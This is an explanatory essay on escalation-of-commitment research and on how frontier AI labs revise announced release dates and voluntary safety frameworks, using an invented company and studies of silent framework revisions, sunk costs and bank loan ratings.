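# Escalation of commitment and how AI labs revise announced timelines and voluntary safety frameworks

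## What have AI labs promised, and in what ways can a promise be revised?

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the most capable level. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These labs often promise publicly to ship a model by a certain date, reach a research goal, or hold a model back if it turns out to be dangerous. Some of these promises later become burdensome, and the labs change them. All five companies have rewritten their published safety policies at least once.

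Researchers in psychology and management study a related failure called escalation of commitment, which means continuing or increasing investment in a chosen course after evidence that it is failing. Reducing or ending that commitment is called de-escalation. A commonly suspected cause of escalation is sunk cost, which is money, time or effort that can't be recovered and shouldn't affect the next decision. But competition can also explain much of what AI labs do, because it makes promises harder to keep. A company that drops a safety rule because a rival is about to take its customers may be behaving badly without making any mistake about sunk costs.

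### Three kinds of promise

A release date is the simplest kind of promise. If a lab says a product will be out in June, anyone can check in June whether it is. But a lab that meets the date may still be hiding problems, since outsiders can't easily see how finished the product is.

Target dates for research milestones are looser promises. Suppose a lab announces that its AI will do the work of a junior researcher by next autumn. This sets an exact date for an imprecise achievement, and the lab usually decides for itself whether it has succeeded. It can therefore keep the date and still weaken the promise by lowering the standard for success.

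Safety commitments are often conditional. The lab promises that if a model proves able to do something dangerous, it will take certain precautions before going further. Such a promise can require almost nothing of the lab for years, because it takes effect only when a test shows the dangerous capability, and the lab normally runs that test itself. Some safety commitments also have dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. It will be easy to check whether the companies hire auditors on time, but harder to check whether the auditors get to see anything useful.

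### How a safety framework works

Labs put most of their conditional promises into a safety framework, a published policy on how the lab will test models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In the standard design, the lab tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the lab must have stronger protections, called safeguards, in place. The promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready is called the pause commitment, and it can cover training, release or both.

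In an invented example, a company called Tarn tests whether people with an undergraduate biology degree can use its new model to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. The model crosses Tarn's threshold if they succeed at least twice as often as similar people with only a search engine. Above the threshold, Tarn requires filters that outside experts cannot get around in 100 hours of trying, and security that keeps criminal hackers from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It will not release the model without the filters or train a stronger one without the security. In March, Tarn announces that the model will go on sale on 1 June. In late April, the tests show that people with the model succeed three times as often, and the experts get around the filters in nine hours. The engineers think a fix will take until September.

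The example is based on one in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), where METR explained the idea. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its version, a developer that cannot prevent misuse for bioweapons must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot prevent theft of the model's weights must secure them as well as it can and avoid building more models of that kind until its security improves.

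One reason to write all this down beforehand, given in *The current state of RSPs*, is that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on what to do about a particular sign. Planning ahead also means choosing the response before there is a finished model with a launch date.

Real frameworks are more complicated than Tarn's. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that the tests would go off before training reached the real danger. If a test went off and the protections were missing, Anthropic would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests, update the policy and carry on. This provision is sensible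 because early tests will sometimes be wrong, but it also gives the lab a permitted way out of its promise just when the promise becomes hard to keep. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the lab had replaced a test because it was flawed or because its result was inconvenient.

Not every framework has all of these parts. Of the twelve companies surveyed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

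### The voluntary promises so far

The first big joint promise was the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced on 21 July 2023. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight pledges, including to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, protect model weights, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The text contained no thresholds and no commitment to pause. It also set no deadlines or reporting schedule, so researchers who later scored compliance had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

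Anthropic published the first voluntary safety framework on 19 September 2023. The company called its commitments its "current best guess" and said that course correction would almost certainly be necessary (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

In May 2024, sixteen companies jointly pledged to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France was to host in February 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text allows their approaches to evolve, but they promised to be open about any changes and explain them publicly. A company that quietly weakens its published framework therefore breaks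 this promise as well as those in the framework. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks.

Governments have since kept collecting voluntary pledges. Six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The auditor deadline comes from this accord. Duball summarises it as a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits, and notes that the US is staying with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December, several labs also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten points on responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

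### What can happen when a promise becomes costly

In late April, Tarn has a launch date and a safety rule, and it cannot keep both as written. Broadly, five things can happen to a promise in this situation.

Tarn can keep its safety rule, delay the launch to September and explain why. Outsiders would then expect the system card, the document a lab publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, to include the threshold result and the repaired filters. People learn something about a lab from a kept promise only if the lab had to give something up to keep it. If the model had not crossed the threshold, Tarn would have complied with its framework, but nobody would have learned much about Tarn.

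The company can escalate its commitment after management hears that the filters don't work, by moving more engineers onto the June launch, buying more advertising and repeating the date in public. From outside, escalation looks like reaffirmed targets and rising spending after bad news. It is hard to show that the bad news had reached the people deciding, and that going on was unreasonable given what they knew. Experimenters can control both of these things, but someone reading a company's press releases can't, so leaked documents and staff accounts are important evidence in real cases.

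Corner-cutting means keeping a date or promise in name while reducing the work that people understood it to require. Tarn could repeat the test with new outside experts, give them five hours with the filters instead of 100, and report that no one broke them in the time available. Or it could call the June launch a "preview" and decide that previews don't count as releases. The signs are short testing periods, thin or late system cards, and testers who complain about access. Comparing versions of the framework wouldn't reveal corner-cutting, because the text hasn't changed. Corner-cutting also overlaps with escalation, because a lab that won't move a date often meets it by cutting corners.

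In a quiet revision, the company changes the text without saying so. Tarn, for example, replaces "twice as often" with "substantially more often" and uploads the new file. To detect the change, an observer needs both versions and whatever the company published about the update. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, made this comparison systematically, tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and checking whether a reader of the company's own account would learn of each material change. Eight of the pairs came with an account. Of their 392 material changes, 64% were silent under a strict standard, which requires the account to identify the change and its direction, and 30% were silent under a lenient standard, which requires it only to point to the commitment or its general class.

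xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu leaves them out of the rate. Counting their 88 changes as silent would lift the strict figure to about 71%.

Those totals include commitments that got stronger. The closest thing to a count of quiet revisions covers only changes for which there was an account. Of these, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent on the strict standard, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In an example close to Tarn's, Google DeepMind had defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

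The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human besides Zhu coded independently. The coders disagreed mainly about whether changes were "announced" or "partly announced", so the lenient 30% is the more reliable figure. An unannounced change also doesn't prove that a company meant to hide it. Zhu points out that changelog writers may simply be keen on the parts they added. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public document. "Quiet revision" is therefore best read as a description of the public record that leaves the motive open.

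The last possibility is an honest revision, in which the lab says what it has weakened and why, and leaves the old version visible. Tarn would announce that it no longer intends to meet the 100-hour standard, and anyone could compare the two versions.

### When is a revision honest?

Five tests help, and a revision can pass some and fail others.

Timing is probably the most important feature of a revision. If a lab changes a rule before it knows whether the rule will constrain it, it can't be tailoring the change to an awkward result. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to record updates in the document before implementing them, with board approval. In METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers, a committee reviews changes at least two weeks before adoption. California law requires less. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days after a material change to publish the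 modified framework and a justification, so a company could comply and still tell the public only after making the change.

The lab should also say plainly what it is weakening. METR set a demanding standard for labs that use the competitor clause, which lets a lab lower its safeguards if rivals proceed without similar ones. METR wrote that such a lab should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.

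When a lab first makes a promise, it also needs to be plain about whether and when it could revise that promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a lead author on the third version of Anthropic's policy wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy but was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post objected that staff had never described the commitment to him as conditional on what rivals did.

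The Seoul signatories also promised to give reasons for revisions. A reason is useful if outsiders can check it, such as new data showing that a test raises false alarms.

The fourth test is whether readers can trace the change to the old text. A company can explain at length why it rewrote a policy and still fail this test by not listing what it changed. The best tool is a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. When Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, the redline showed all five material changes, while the prose summaries published with it failed to identify two of them on the strict standard. In the policies METR surveyed in 2025, Anthropic committed to a changelog, while Microsoft said only that it would publish updates "where appropriate" and xAI only that it intended to publish updates.

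The last test is whether the lab offers something in return. If Tarn drops the 100-hour standard but gives an outside body the power to delay releases, it has accepted a new constraint, which is some evidence that it wasn't only trying to escape its commitment. This is the weakest of the five tests, because a lab that removes a worthless rule doesn't need to replace it, and new commitments can draw attention away from the ones that were dropped.

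A lab can explain the main change in a revision while staying silent about others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites the third version of Anthropic's framework, which removed the company's unilateral pledge to pause, as an example of a change that came with an explanation. But Zhu classed 58 of that revision's 86 material changes as silent under the strict standard.

### Which commitment?

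Suppose Tarn raises its threshold from twice as often to four times as often, declares the model safely below it, and ships on 1 June. Tarn has escalated its commitment to the launch plan, because it continued despite evidence that the plan was failing. It has also given up its commitment to the safety rule as soon as the rule became hard to follow. "Tarn escalated" therefore means little unless the speaker says which commitment they have in mind.

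A lab that delays a launch to finish its safeguards revises the date but keeps the rule. Labs can also escalate their commitment to safety rules, for example by spending more and more on a test because they once announced it prominently, even though it no longer measures anything. Dropping that test would be healthy de-escalation, even though a count of weakened commitments would include it.

The June launch also wouldn't show that sunk costs had influenced Tarn's managers. A rival was due to release in the same week, so they might have launched regardless of how much they had already spent. Evidence for the psychological account has to show something that competition doesn't explain, for example that managers who had personally announced the date pushed harder to go ahead than colleagues who faced the same rivals but hadn't announced it.

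## Why do people and organisations persist with a failing plan?

Research on escalation of commitment began with an experiment that compared people who had made a decision with people who had only inherited it. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to play a financial officer at a company whose earnings were falling. The company had an extra $10 million for development, all of which had to go to either consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that a different officer had already chosen one. The students then saw the accounts from five years later. For some, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and for the rest it was the other way round. Every student then split another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

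Staw measured commitment by how much of the new money went to the division chosen the first time. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The averages for the other three groups were between about $8 million and $9.5 million. So bad results led people to put more money in, but mostly when they had made the original choice themselves.

Staw explained this as self-justification. Cutting off the money would mean admitting a mistake, which is presumably harder in front of an audience. Sending more money lets people keep believing their first choice was sound and only needs more time.

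### Does Staw's result hold up?

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) counts 3,007 citations of Staw's paper. Far fewer researchers have rerun the experiment, and their results are mixed. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) found no escalation, though it used only the condition that should produce it, in which participants choose a division and then see it fail.

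Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) didn't find the effect either. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising, regardless of who had made the first choice. But they left out a step in which Staw had the students who made the first choice write a short justification of it, and this may matter a good deal if self-justification is the mechanism.

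Dhanda and colleagues followed the original study more closely, with 400 online participants and a plan registered in advance. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants allocated to the originally chosen division.

| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 11.49 | 8.41 |
| Another officer | 9.02 | 6.99 |

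Dhanda and colleagues call this partial support for Staw. People did favour their own choices over someone else's, but after good results as well as bad ones. Participants who had made the first choice gave their division about $3 million less after failure than after success, whereas Staw's students had given about $4 million more. On average, those whose division had failed gave it less than $10 million, which was half of the money available. That looks more like reluctance to abandon a choice completely than like escalation. In the same paper, the team reran a 2007 experiment by Wong and Kwong in which responsibility and possible regret had increased escalation, but could not reproduce the result.

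People who choose a division probably liked it better to begin with, and they may also favour it five imaginary years later simply because they still like it. People who inherit a choice often wouldn't have made it themselves. An experimenter who varies responsibility therefore also varies how much the participants believe in the plan.

Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, tried to separate the two explanations in experiments with real money. Participants played a simplified poker game against a computer, deciding at each stage whether to spend points to reveal another card or quit and keep their remaining points. In some rounds they had placed the earlier bets themselves, and in others the computer had placed them. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each for a bonus of up to €7.80. They were more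 likely to keep betting when the earlier bets were their own, even after the researchers accounted for the chance of losing. The next two experiments also measured whether players had favoured the initial bet. Both responsibility and preference made people more likely to continue.

In the same experiments, players who weren't responsible for the earlier bets, or hadn't liked them, were more likely to quit rounds that were worth continuing. Escalation researchers mostly ignore this opposite error. A new manager who cancels a predecessor's project may be making it, even though the decision looks admirably disciplined.

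The broadest check on these explanations is a 2012 meta-analysis of the causes of escalation by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles. Doerflinger and colleagues report that it found a small positive effect of preferring the initial choice, which Sleesman's team judged too small to explain away the effect of responsibility. The team also compared studies in which participants made the first decision themselves with studies in which the experimenter assigned it to them. If preference were the main cause, escalation should be stronger among people who made the choice themselves, since people mostly choose what they like, but the team found no difference. Doerflinger and colleagues point out that this is also a problem for self-justification, because people who made the choice themselves should feel more responsible.

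*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical review essay, concludes from the meta-analysis that escalation is several behaviours with different causes. Some people are protecting their image, some have interests that differ from their employer's, and some lack information or alternatives. That reading fits the uneven replications fairly well. It is also consistent with *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates in which responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary for it.

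### Money already spent

Sunk cost is the explanation most people have heard of. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports ten experiments on it, nine of them questionnaires for college students. In the best known, students imagine being president of an airline that has invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when another firm starts selling a plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. In another version, the company has spent nothing, and an employee suggests using $1 million to develop a plane that radar can't detect. Only 10 of 60 students said yes. Arkes and Blumer wondered whether students were rejecting the plane because it seemed cheap and inferior, so they raised the proposed spending to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

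They also asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among people who read that the company had already invested and 34% among those who read that it had spent nothing. Earlier spending therefore seems to go with more optimistic forecasts as well as a greater willingness to spend. This would be hard to spot in a real company, because the recorded forecast would make continuing look reasonable.

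In one experiment outside the classroom, the first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. This is fairly weak evidence for the sunk cost effect, although it is often treated as the cleanest. Each group had fewer than 20 people, the differences only just passed a lenient statistical test, and people with the $7 discount went about as often as people with the $2 discount. By the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly.

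Another result is harder to explain by sunk cost than Arkes and Blumer allow. They asked students to imagine that they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Slightly over half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning a choice of the same trips in a radio contest, 44 of 86 still picked the $100 one. Nobody in that version had paid anything, so sunk cost can't explain their choice. Some students may have assumed that a more expensive trip must be better, despite what the question told them.

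Arkes and Blumer thought that people honour sunk costs because they don't want to seem wasteful. In one of their scenarios, a printing company's owner can buy a bankrupt rival's excellent press for $10,000. Of the students who read that the owner had just bought new delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press. Only 53% would when the owner had just bought a new press instead, although the rival's press offered the same proportional improvement in both versions. Here the fear of waste stops people from spending, so sunk costs don't always lead to more investment. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a later replication of Arkes's work on wastefulness, reproduced two of the three studies it tested.

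Later evidence on sunk costs is mixed as well. Wang and Keil (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, pooled 20 experiments and found a large average effect that was stronger for information technology projects. The effect varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. But Doerflinger's poker players became less likely to continue as their own earlier bets added up, although each new bet also cost twice as much as the last. Effort may work differently from money. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe a series of failed attempts to replicate a sunk cost effect for mental work, and say researchers still disagree about whether mental effort produces one.

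### Nearness to the end

The radar plane question has a flaw that did not get proper attention for some years. In the first version, the company has spent a lot of money, but the plane is also 90% complete. A student who says yes might care about the money already spent, or might just want to finish something nearly done.

Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource-Allocation Decisions*, ran two experiments that varied sunk cost and completion separately, since a project can, for example, have used 90% of its budget and be only a tenth finished. They concluded that completion may dominate any effect of sunk cost. A follow-up, *Too Close to Quit* (1998), tested experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion strongly affected their willingness to invest, with no sign of the usual sunk cost effect.

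This undermines much of the earlier evidence. The large average effect in Wang and Keil's meta-analysis doesn't resolve the problem, because the meta-analysis combines experiments that may not have separated sunk cost from completion.

Being close to the end is also a better reason to continue than having spent a lot, because a nearly finished project usually needs less additional money and its managers can estimate the remaining work more reliably. But people also seem to want to finish for the sake of finishing, even when the product will be worthless, as the radar plane probably would be. Being near the end may also affect what managers tell others. In three studies, one of groups and two of individuals, *The Consequences of Completion* linked high completion and further investment to a willingness to conceal bad news about a project.

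### Why a loss makes a gamble attractive

Loss framing explains persistence without assuming that people need to justify themselves. It comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, which holds that each extra dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Someone already down $5,000 will hardly notice losing another $10.

Arkes and Blumer borrow an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game, and a blizzard begins. One got his ticket free and the other paid $12. Suppose sitting through the storm is as unpleasant as losing $25, and the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size in dollars. (Prospect theory requires only a curve of this general shape.) The storm then causes 5 units of pain. If the game gives 5 units of pleasure, the friend with the free ticket doesn't mind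 whether he goes.

The friend who paid is already $12 down. If he stays at home, his pain is the square root of 12, or about 3.5 units. If he goes, the storm raises his total loss to 37, and his pain is the square root of 37, or about 6.1 units. The game gives him 5 units of pleasure, which leaves him only 1.1 units below zero. He therefore goes, because the two losses hurt less together than they would separately.

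The calculation works only if he still counts the $12 as part of tonight's loss. If he had written it off when he bought the ticket, he would be as indifferent as his friend. According to prospect theory, people also find a loss especially painful when it is certain. Stopping a project makes its loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of recovery, however small. Managers therefore have a reason to continue even if they didn't start the project.

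In their last poker experiment, Doerflinger and colleagues described the same outcomes as losses to some players and as gains to others. Players who heard them described as losses were more likely to keep betting. An earlier study they review found that such framing affected participants only when they had little information about the context. Executives normally have a great deal, so framing could affect their decisions less.

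The way a choice is framed can also affect whether people persist. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, argued that bad news makes people want to act, whatever the action is. They rewrote the radar plane scenario so that some participants had to authorise a new budget to continue, while others had to order a stop. In the first of four experiments, willingness to continue averaged 57 out of 100 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping did. Across all four experiments, the effect was smaller, at 0.37 standard deviations.

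In Staw's experiment and the original radar plane question, continuing meant handing over money, which participants may have seen as the active choice. Many company projects continue unless someone stops them. If Feldman and Wong are right, the classic experiments could overstate escalation in such projects.

### When an organisation can't stop

Almost all of this research concerns individuals, as Ross and Staw (1993) observed in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*. They studied a real company, the Long Island Lighting Company, which announced the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant in New York State in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and inflation explains only a small part of the increase. The company finally abandoned the plant before it had started operating, under an agreement negotiated with the state.

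Ross and Staw thought the case supported a model in which the reasons for continuing change over time. At first, people continue mainly because the project looks worthwhile. When results turn bad, its backers face psychological and social pressure to defend it. Later still, the organisation's jobs, contracts and budgets depend on the project, so it can carry on even if hardly anyone still believes in it. This organisational inertia doesn't require anyone to make a mistake about sunk costs. A department head can think a plant is a terrible investment and also see that cancelling it would eliminate the department.

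*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* gives a similar account of Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together. The British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster, but political and legal problems made withdrawal very difficult. At each stage, continuing served the interests of some group of politicians and officials. The public lost money, but the people making the decisions didn't bear most of that loss. The essay suggests that the most convincing examples of sunk cost behaviour come from organisations, and that competition and other non-psychological pressures probably cause them.

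Shoreham is one case, and researchers studied it because it went so badly, so we can't use it to work out how much each pressure contributed. It shows that a company can stay committed for more than two decades, which no classroom experiment could show. It also suggests that ending the commitment may depend on a deal with someone outside the company.

### When is it reasonable to continue?

Michael Bowen, a management researcher, argued in 1987 that much of what his colleagues called escalation was a reasonable response to unclear evidence. A bad year might mean a project is doomed, or just that it needs more money. The manager has to decide before knowing which, and an observer who knows the outcome can easily call the decision a mistake.

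Suppose 100 projects each receive a bad report halfway through. Finishing each one costs another $1 million, and 40 of them will recover and earn $4 million each, but nobody can tell in advance which 40. Finishing all of them costs $100 million and brings in $160 million, so the managers should continue, even though 60 projects will fail. A researcher who later collects famous failures will find 60 managers who received a warning and ignored it, and probably won't study the 40 who also persisted but whose projects recovered.

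In general, a decision-maker should compare the expected value of finishing, minus the remaining cost, with the expected result of stopping. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) includes costs that arise only if a project ends, which might be contract penalties or redundancy payments. Money already spent doesn't enter this comparison directly, but it can indicate how likely the project is to finish. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues that past spending is irrelevant only if the chance of finishing in the next period stays exactly constant. For example, someone who has waited 20 minutes for a bus that comes every half hour should probably wait a little longer. If buses were due every five minutes, the same wait would suggest that something had gone wrong.

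In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a computer model of how organisations recommit resources. The model produced the familiar pattern of escalation without any decision errors, so rising spending after bad news doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

But the objection doesn't invalidate the experiments. In the radar plane example, spending the last $1 million at a 41% chance of success makes sense if a successful plane would bring in more than about $2.4 million. At 34%, the plane would have to bring in more than about $2.9 million. This difference seems far too small to explain why 85% said yes in one version and 17% in the other. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports a better experiment that removes the ambiguity. People earned a lottery through real work and were then offered a strictly better one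 in exchange. Most accepted, but 23% kept the worse lottery. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to value things they already own, but the result still shows that some people persist for bad reasons.

### From classroom experiments to company boards

Dhanda and colleagues list three features of an escalation situation: someone has invested in a course of action, has received negative feedback about it, and can choose to continue or withdraw. The invented company Tarn's situation has all three in late April, but so does that of almost every company with a troubled product. Identifying a harmful escalation therefore depends mostly on what the decision-makers had heard and whether continuing was unreasonable given that information, both of which were hard to show in Tarn's case.

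The observer also has to say who the option was worse for, because launching in June might be the best commercial decision for Tarn and still expose the public to serious danger.

Finding out why managers continued is harder still, because the person who started a project usually knows more about it, likes it better and has more to lose if it ends. An observer can compare managers who announced a plan with colleagues who didn't, and can also look at what happens when a new manager takes over. But a successor who cancels the project might be making the opposite mistake that Doerflinger's poker players made.

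Most of the experiments also used students or online volunteers making imaginary investments. Executives have more experience and better advice, which ought to help, but they also have careers and reputations at stake, which could easily make escalation worse. Some evidence comes from managers and working organisations. The bank managers in *Too Close to Quit* responded to completion much as students did. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two of Staw and Ross's recommendations in a working organisation, because the supporting research had mostly used students. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who hadn't made the first one, but the other recommendation failed. In two experiments published in 2026, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that innovation managers' later escalation depended on whether their earlier mistake had been persisting with a failing project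 or abandoning a promising one.

The managers in the 2026 experiments were still responding to researchers' scenarios. A board's decision involves several people, legal duties, outside investors and rivals, and almost no experiment includes all of these. The laboratory evidence is therefore a reason to look for self-justification or a wish to finish in a company's decisions, but it does not establish either as the cause.

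## What makes an announced plan hard or easy to change?

Most participants in the escalation experiments made their decisions in private, with nobody outside the laboratory waiting to see whether they stuck to them. When a company announces a release date or a safety rule, its customers, investors, employees and rivals may be waiting to see whether it follows through. Announcing a plan can therefore make it harder to change, because changing it would embarrass the managers or lose them something concrete, such as a contract or a job. This helps when the plan is good, but it can also keep a bad plan in place. At Tarn, the invented company whose model crossed its biology threshold in April, publicity could hold the managers to their safety rule or to their 1 June launch.

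### What an audience adds

*Face-saving and entrapment* (Brockner, Rubin and Lang, 1981) describes conflicts in which people who have invested heavily without reaching their goal feel compelled to justify the spending by investing more, even when they will probably fail. Staw's self-justification theory concerns how people look to themselves, while face-saving concerns how they look to others. *Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position* describes experiments by Brown (1970) in which participants gave up money to avoid looking foolish in front of an audience that was evaluating them. Brown's participants were performing, though, and had no failing project to abandon.

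In Fox and Staw (1979), business students played administrators deciding how much money to put into a policy that was going badly. The students differed in how secure their jobs were and how much resistance the policy faced. Those with both insecure jobs and strong resistance committed the most money. An administrator in that position who changes course gives her opponents evidence that they were right.

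She may also be acting sensibly. Suppose she will certainly lose her job if she drops the policy, and has a 20% chance of keeping it if she carries on. Continuing is then better for her, however much it harms her employer, and she has reason to do it even if she feels no urge to justify herself. Incentives therefore explain Fox and Staw's result at least as well as pride does.

In several other experiments, however, including one by Simonson and Nye (1992), people who had to justify their decisions to others escalated less. This may be because audiences want different things. People who expect an audience to admire consistency will stay with the plan, while people who expect awkward questions about the evidence have a reason to re-examine that evidence. On this view, the effect of announcing a plan depends on who is listening and what they will ask about.

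### Ways to make stopping easier

Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several methods of getting people out of a losing course of action. They found that people were less committed to it if they had set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change policy if they missed it. Making failure less threatening to the person in charge also reduced commitment. Minimum targets are attractive because people choose them before they have a result to defend. A lab uses much the same idea when it sets a capability threshold in its safety framework before training the model.

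They also found that judging people on how they made a decision, instead of on how it turned out, helped reduce escalation. Judging them on outcomes tended to increase it. If Tarn's board tells the head of product that her bonus depends on a successful June launch, she has a strong reason to keep hoping the launch will succeed. If the board says it will examine how she weighed the test results, she can recommend a delay without failing at her job.

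FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate this last finding, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as failed. Schulz-Hardt's team followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger version of the treatment. Neither experiment found an effect of either kind of accountability. Judging the process may still be good management for other reasons, but relying on it to stop an escalation would be unwise. The replication tested only accountability, so it isn't evidence against setting limits in advance, though the evidence for doing so is thin.

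Schwenk (1988) suggested appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. Experiments gave this only marginal support.

A more drastic method is to replace the person who decides. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years to see whether new executives gave up on problem loans sooner. A bank that expects a loan to go bad sets aside money for the loss, and later writes the loan off. Turnover among senior executives predicted both steps, as we would expect if the people who approved the loans had been reluctant to admit the loans were bad.

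But executives can also lose their jobs over bad loans, so the losses may have caused some of the turnover. A new executive also has a selfish reason to write off loans early, because the predecessor takes the blame and later results look better. Some of those loans may have been worth keeping. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in a test in a working organisation, also found only conditional support for changing the decision-maker.

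### How a remedy can discourage bad news

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that wrote rules to limit escalation of commitment. Loan staff may stay loyal for too long to a borrower they have backed, so the bank required extra monitoring once staff rated a borrower as risky. Staff then became reluctant to assign that rating.

The rating was supposed to record how likely a borrower was to repay, but a poor rating also triggered closer monitoring of the loan. An officer whose client was in trouble could report it and accept the scrutiny, or she could decide that the client was only having a bad quarter. Evidence about a struggling business is often ambiguous enough to support either view.

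Such a rule can leave a bank worse off than having no rule, because the bank loses accurate ratings as well as the monitoring it wanted. It can also make the monitoring look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 borrowers deserve the risky rating, staff assign it to 40 of them, and the monitoring leads the bank to stop lending to 30. In the bank's records, the rule worked in 75% of cases, but it worked for only 30% of the borrowers it was meant to catch.

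Loan officers might avoid giving a borrower a bad rating because they fear the scrutiny, or because they sincerely believe in borrowers they chose themselves. Evidence from another bank helps to separate these explanations. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied the Argentine business of a large multinational bank, where loan officers rated their corporate borrowers each month from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years, so officers could predict when a colleague was likely to take over and see the file.

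Over the first two years with a borrower, loan officers' ratings became more optimistic than those of other banks, and worse at predicting default. Both trends reversed during the third year. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, with other banks' ratings held constant. At the end of the third year, the gap was 28 percentage points. The same change appeared for borrowers who ended up staying with their officer, so the prospect of a handover was enough to produce it. Computer-generated ratings of the same borrowers, based on a formula the officers couldn't adjust, showed no such pattern.

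Self-justification does not easily explain this timing. An officer is just as responsible for a loan in month 34 as in month 24 and has defended it for longer, so the need to justify it should, if anything, have grown. But the risk of exposure had changed. Officers who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms. When a successor revealed the bad news instead, it damaged the first officer's career two to four times as much. The successor faced no penalty for a downgrade in the first six months.

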